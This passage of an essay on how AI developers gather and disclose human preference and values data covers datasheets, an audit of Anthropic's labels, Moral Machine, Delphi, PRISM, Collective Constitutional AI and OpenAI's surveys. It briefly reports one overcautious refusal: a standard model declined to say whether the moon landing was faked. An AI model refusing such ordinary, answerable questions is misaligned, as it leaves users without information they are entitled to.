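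Companies that let anyone download their models aren't necessarily more open about this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable releases of such models came with the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

### One answer on a datasheet

A datasheet is a form that the creators of a dataset fill in and publish with it. Its questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what others should use it for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018.

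Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) filled in a datasheet for *Value Imprint*, in which they added their own labels to existing datasets, including Anthropic's from 2022. They answered "Not applicable" to the question of whether the people concerned consented to the collection and use of their data.

Obi and colleagues had downloaded the data and never dealt with the original annotators, which is presumably why they answered that the question didn't apply. But the Anthropic dataset contains about 160,000 comparisons made by people, so the question does apply. "Unknown" would have been more accurate, and later researchers would have known to ask Anthropic.

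CrowdWorkSheets, a framework that Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, is designed for data from crowdworkers and makes such an answer harder to give. It has questions about how the creators chose and paid annotators and how they dealt with disagreement. It also asks whether they told annotators about the release of the data and whether annotators can withdraw it. For a project that compared answers about the affair, a useful entry on the last two points might read:

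> Before starting, annotators read that their choices would help train a public chatbot and that we might publish those choices under a random code. We did not name the chatbot. Annotators had 30 days to withdraw a choice, and 9 of the 412 did so. We cannot remove choices from copies that other people have downloaded.

According to the entry, the annotators didn't know which chatbot it was. Without that disclosure, a critic could not object that they should have known.

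Developers fill in these forms themselves, so a false entry may go unnoticed. The forms also usually accompany published datasets, and only one of the six model families in the *Decoding Alignment* survey, Claude, had a public set of preference labels. But a company could publish the form without the data.

### Looking for values in the labels

Anthropic published its 2022 comparisons, so outsiders can search the data itself for values. Obi and colleagues listed seven kinds of value, drawn from 120 articles, mostly in philosophy journals. Five researchers then labeled 6,501 examples from the dataset by hand with the value that seemed dominant in each.

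| Value | Share of the 6,501 examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking, for immediate use | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The coders applied the categories consistently. On 200 examples that all five coded, their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

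The researchers used these codes to train a classifier, a program that assigns each text to a category, and ran it on the whole Anthropic dataset and two others. They checked 500 of its results and found that 84 per cent were right. The classifier seems to have undercounted the rarest category, justice and rights, to which it assigned only 1.8 per cent of the Anthropic texts, against 3.1 per cent in the hand-coded sample. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the sample was random and the 3.1 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points.

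Obi and colleagues conclude that the data lean towards practical information and contain little about justice or well-being, which could leave a model badly prepared for questions about them. This concern about coverage is reasonable, but it is much less clear that the percentages describe what the annotators valued.

In one example, a user asks which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the coders filed it under wisdom and knowledge. In another, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred reply complies by suggesting a new definition of "woman". The coders filed this under civility and tolerance, though they noted that the reply was unethical. The category evidently reflects the conversation's topic, even when the preferred reply goes against the value.

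A comparison of the replies that annotators chose with those they rejected supports the same conclusion. The classifier found concern for justice in 1.76 per cent of both the chosen and the rejected texts, which suggests that annotators did not favour replies that showed more of it. It found wisdom and knowledge in 33.8 per cent of the chosen texts and 33.7 per cent of the rejected ones. The classifier's limits may partly explain the similarity, because it read at most 128 tokens of each text, or roughly 100 words. In a long conversation, it may have stopped before the final reply, where the two versions differ.

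Both replies about the affair would probably fall into the same category, perhaps empathy, so the choice between honesty and discretion would not appear in the results. The categories also affect what an audit can find. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are mostly Western, that one example can express several values, and that a different list could lead to a different interpretation.

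An audit like this can still find subjects missing from a dataset and offensive replies that annotators preferred. It can't show why they preferred a reply, because the labels don't include reasons. A developer could ask some annotators for a one-line reason with each choice and publish the reasons with the labels. An auditor would need to read these carefully, since people in Wu's experiment readily justified choices they hadn't made, but could at least compare the reasons with the instructions.

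### What publication could cost

Publishing facts about annotators can reveal who they are. Anthropic reported in 2022 that 10 per cent of its annotators identified as LGBTQ+. Chalkidis puts the early groups of annotators at 30 to 40 people, so this was three or four people, in a project whose regular workers talked every day on Slack. A reader probably couldn't identify anyone from the percentage alone, but might from a table that combined it with age and education. A company can avoid this by publishing each characteristic separately and merging groups of fewer than, say, ten people. Individual choices are riskier to publish, even with codes in place of names, because researchers have trained models to recognise which worker wrote an example.

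A company can reasonably keep the problems it pays experts to write secret from rivals, but it has little commercial reason to withhold the number of annotators, their countries and their average pay, because rivals would learn much less from these. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, but the risk of a copyright claim hardly explains why developers don't disclose wages.

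IBM's full score shows that a company can disclose a good deal, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think these customers ask for more assurance because they take on some of the model's risks. A company whose users never ask about annotators has less to gain from disclosure, so regulators may have to require it.

Disclosing some details carries a more serious risk of gaming. An annotator who knew which test items had gold-standard answers could memorise them, and people who knew exactly how much a thumbs-up counted could organise a campaign to change a chatbot's politics. But a company can describe its rules without revealing the test items. For example, it could disclose that it repeats some questions and drops annotators who contradict themselves too often, without saying which questions it repeats. Some annotators would try harder to remember their earlier answers,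 but all of them would know how the company was judging them.

The easiest document for a developer to publish would be the notice that annotators read before they start. The developer has already written it, and it needn't identify anyone. Thousands of contractors may have seen it, so it is unlikely to contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Outsiders could then check whether the people who supplied the "human preferences" knew they were doing so.

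## How have projects openly asked people for their moral views?

Some projects tell people from the start that they are being asked about their values. These projects differ in how much they explain about the purpose, what they ask, how they incorporate the answers into a model, and whether participants learn the result.

### Two early collections

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine website in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it would kill, for example three elderly pedestrians or two young passengers. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues reported nearly 40 million choices by people in 233 countries and territories. On average, visitors preferred to spare humans over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old.

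The Moral Machine website described itself as a way to gather human views on moral decisions by machines, so visitors knew the subject. At the end, it showed them how their choices compared with other people's. Visitors probably didn't foresee that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues would use the choices of 1.3 million of them to build an experimental program that settles new dilemmas by a simulated vote.

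The main objection to the Moral Machine was that visitors had to choose which group a self-driving car should spare, so the site recorded a preference for the young even from people who thought a car should ignore age. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people the option of treating everyone equally, and most took it. Critics also pointed out that the site's visitors had selected themselves and were disproportionately young men. Awad and colleagues accepted this, but replied that such people were also likely to be among the first to buy self-driving cars. That reply leaves out pedestrians, who would encounter these cars without having bought one. Awad and colleagues added that policymakers didn't have to follow public opinion but should know about it, because people might reject cars whose ethics they disliked.

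Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, gave a short moral verdict on any situation a person typed in. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples, drawn largely from existing datasets in which American crowdworkers had judged everyday behaviour. Those workers knew they were giving moral judgments, but they had finished before Delphi existed, so nobody could have asked them whether they wanted to help build it.

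An early public version of Delphi rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected more generally that a summary of crowdworkers' opinions isn't ethics, and that presenting it as verdicts makes it look like ethics. Jiang and colleagues replied that they were describing people's judgments, not prescribing what is right, and that AI systems already affect people in ways that call for some moral sense. They also warned users not to treat the answers as advice, though users were likely to expect more than a description from a program named after an oracle.

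### PRISM and the choice of who rates

Most researchers who trained language models on human feedback in these years didn't ask openly about values or recruit widely. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that almost all the recent ones used crowdworkers. In at least 13, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing the principles or judging the results.

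In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to widen the group by recruiting 1,500 people on Prolific. The participants were born in 75 countries and included samples meant to represent the British and American populations. They first described their values and wrote their own instructions for an ideal AI. Then they held conversations with chatbots, two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Ghafouri and colleagues later found that people in it contradicted themselves.

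Participants read in the consent form that the study was about their preferences regarding AI, that a model might write something biased or harmful, and that the researchers would publish the data under a code instead of their names. They could skip questions about their background. They could also leave at any time, though without pay for the stage they were in, and had 14 days to withdraw their data. An ethics committee at the University of Oxford approved the study.

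The form was less clear about who would use the data. It mentioned research, publications, and sharing with other researchers, but the terms of the published dataset also allow people to use it to develop AI systems, including large language models. Someone who agreed to a public release would have had to guess that a company could train a chatbot on her ratings.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities of a chatbot were to them. They largely agreed that qualities such as being factual and fluent were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Although they had signed up to give their values, they differed widely on whether a chatbot should reflect those values, with an average score of 54.

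The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what the conversations were about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa, and Llama 7B seven places lower among those in Asia. A small model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones. Some of these differences may be noise, because the order of the top ten models kept changing when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random.

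Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They let groups of different sizes pick the model with the highest average rating and checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people chose better for the population on average than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white.

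No choice of group would have solved the problem entirely. The most popular model among Americans won only 45 per cent of the time when participants saw it beside up to three others. Chance would give 25 per cent with four models, so 45 is well above it, but participants still preferred another model more often than not.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could ask participants for their views but couldn't give them any power over the chatbots that companies release. They call this kind of participation "thin". A developer has to be involved for participants to have that power.

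### A constitution by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to propose general rules for a chatbot. The 1,002 participants matched the adult population of the United States in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race.

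The researchers also admitted only people who had talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months, because trials without this filter had attracted junk answers. They assumed the filter wouldn't distort the sample much, as 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than discussing generative AI with friends or family. The participants probably represent Americans who were already interested in AI, though chatbots will also affect the people left out.

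The instructions were unusually direct about the purpose. Participants read that the researchers would use the rules to instruct a chatbot, that many people would use the chatbot, and that voters would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They voted to agree, disagree or pass on rules that others had proposed, and could then add their own. The researchers began the list with 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, abuse, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, such as keeping up with current events, which left 275 statements.

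To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted participants into groups by how they had voted. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agree with a rule. If the larger group is twice the size, 80 per cent of all participants agree, which would win any ordinary vote. But the rule's score is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. A rule that 88 per cent of each group supports scores 0.77. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second rule would get in.

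The researchers, rather than the voters, decided how many statements to keep. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, so that training would work in much the same way. They then merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

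*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than crowdworkers' choices. It also objects that the collective version amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, since a large group can't outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If 40 participants shared a religion and objected to a rule on religious grounds, the software would probably have counted them as part of one of the two large groups.

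The method also favours rules that hardly anyone would oppose. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, with the typical statement about as divisive on their measure as one that 87.5 per cent favoured and 12.5 per cent opposed. They take this as a sign of common ground between people of different politics. But it is easy to agree that an AI should be honest, kind and fair. Under the public constitution, the chatbot should be as truthful as possible and contribute to the good of humans, but neither principle settles whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

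### How the public's model compared

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. Both models also learned from earlier annotators' labels of which answers were helpful, so the model trained on the public constitution still depended on paid judgments from people who had taken no part in the vote.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

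Human raters also compared the models in conversation, 500 times for each pair. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in helpfulness. On a second scale, the standard model scored 22 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this scale "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

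In one test, the public's model gave answers to political survey questions that were two to three percentage points further from American public opinion than the standard model's, for both conservatives and liberals. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. People who have firm political views may not want a chatbot to have them, and a project that only copied the public's opinions would have missed that preference. On questions with good evidence, the public's model was more forthcoming than the standard model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

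Anthropic later reported, in its model card for Claude 3, that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this project. The project did affect a product, but people who had read that the team would use their rules to "directly instruct" a widely used chatbot might have expected more than one principle.

### Asking for reasons as well as rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare public opinion with the company's existing rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests. They didn't read the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec and checked how often people's rankings agreed with the model's.

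The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it looks because, as OpenAI points out, it had already trained the model on data about human preferences. The model may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI also chose the requests and generated the answers.

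The company turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by a model, and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as impractical or contrary to its principles. One reason worth taking seriously was that a participant judging a single political message has no cause to think about what would happen if someone generated a million of them.

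The same participants also gave reasons in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). After ranking the answers to a request, they rated six possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset held about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Its criteria included warning him about the legal penalties and stating a moral objection to discrimination, but also keeping a neutral tone that didn't scold him.

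Other people can read and dispute criteria like these. But only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so a high score might reflect one person's enthusiasm. The six ready-made criteria may also have influenced which new ones people thought of.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two answers differed in how well they met the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The criteria are therefore a poor guide to what a particular person prefers, but a fair guide to what a group prefers, since they put about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the group's combined ranking.

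The researchers also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per request, which did equally well in this test. To make it, they had to drop some criteria that conflicted. For a request about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, they left out both the criterion that the answer should avoid religious commentary unless the user requested it and the criterion that it should include the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and a developer looking for a simple target would be most tempted to use it.

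Larger samples don't help much if the answers people choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were asked to rank answers by their own preferences, values and interests. In a separate study for the same project, the preferences of 15,000 people in these countries varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. The paper concludes that ordinary methods of collecting preferences can't capture this variety, because people can't choose an answer that no model has offered. Prompting a model to write deliberately different answers helped.

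### What the participants got back

The table compares the five projects that the public debate has mostly been about or that come closest to a developer's decisions.

| Project | What participants were told | What they judged | What their answers became | How they could learn the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | The site gathered views on moral decisions by machines | Dilemmas with two outcomes | Findings, then another team's voting program | The site compared their choices with others' |
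| Delphi | They were judging everyday behaviour | Short descriptions of situations | Training data for a program that gave verdicts | A public demonstration |
| PRISM | Researchers wanted their preferences and would publish the data | Answers in their own conversations | A dataset open to researchers and developers | A published paper and dataset |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Their rules would instruct a lab's chatbot | General rules | A constitution for an experimental model | A published constitution and votes |
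| OpenAI's survey | They should rank answers by their own preferences | Ready-made answers and criteria | Proposed changes to the Model Spec | A public report and dataset |

Participants who looked for the result could usually find something, but publishing a result doesn't confirm that it reflects what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with participants. It could have done so fairly easily, since 685 of them came back for the later study. A few might have pointed out misunderstandings before the company changed the rules.

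Participants should also be able to see the data they are giving. *PrimeX* (2025), a study of how Americans' opinions relate to their worldviews, told 858 participants beforehand how their data was intended to be used. At the end, it let them review their answers and remove them from the dataset. Offering this review takes researchers little effort, and it suits moral questions well because people may not know what their answers reveal until they see them together.

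Small samples are less of a problem for broad questions than for questions about small groups. If 1,000 people are a random sample of a country, a percentage based on all of them is usually accurate to within about three points. But a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have only about 20 members in the sample, and a percentage for them could be off by more than 20 points. The participants in these projects also weren't random samples. They had joined survey sites, had time to spare and, in most of the projects, could read English.

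Developers also keep most of the power, because they choose the questions, examples and cut-off and decide what to adopt. Some of this is unavoidable, and a company should refuse a popular rule that would make its chatbot dangerous. It would be fairer to tell participants in advance which decisions are open, who can overrule them and on what grounds. The company could then publish each rejected proposal with the reason for rejecting it. A survey can't help keep humanity in control of AI while its sponsor is free to ignore the results, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback of this kind as a way to do so.

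### People nobody asked

A consent form covers only the person who signs it, however good the form is. If 1,002 Americans agree to write rules for a chatbot, their consent doesn't cover a student in Kenya who uses the chatbot or a husband whose affair it discusses.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too demanding, because a chatbot's answers can affect almost anyone and a single refusal would block every product. Democracies don't require it either. Laws bind people who voted against them and children who couldn't vote, and most people accept this if the process is fair and they have ways to object.

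Huang and colleagues appeal to procedural fairness, citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people can accept principles they dislike if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. Every participant in their project could propose rules and vote on equal terms, but from outside the project, it looks arbitrary that Americans who follow news about AI had a vote and Kenyans didn't. Huang and colleagues don't claim to speak even for the American public as a whole.

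Coyne draws on philosophers who think countries should choose political representatives by lot, which would give everyone the same chance of serving. Choosing a panel at random could justify its decisions to people who weren't picked, provided they had been in the draw. A lottery among American adults wouldn't justify the panel's decisions in this way to a Kenyan student, who couldn't have been picked.

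If users could adjust a chatbot to their own values, fewer people would have to live with other people's choices, and PRISM's results suggest that many would welcome this. OpenAI is also considering several sets of defaults instead of one. But these changes would help only users. If a chatbot suits its user perfectly but gives her bad advice about her friend's marriage, the couple are no better off.

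A developer probably owes these people something other than a request for consent. It could consult those most exposed to a particular harm before it settles the rules that concern them, even if they don't use the product. It could offer a way to complain that doesn't require an account. It could also avoid telling them that "the public" chose the rules when it in fact consulted a thousand people and made the final decision itself.
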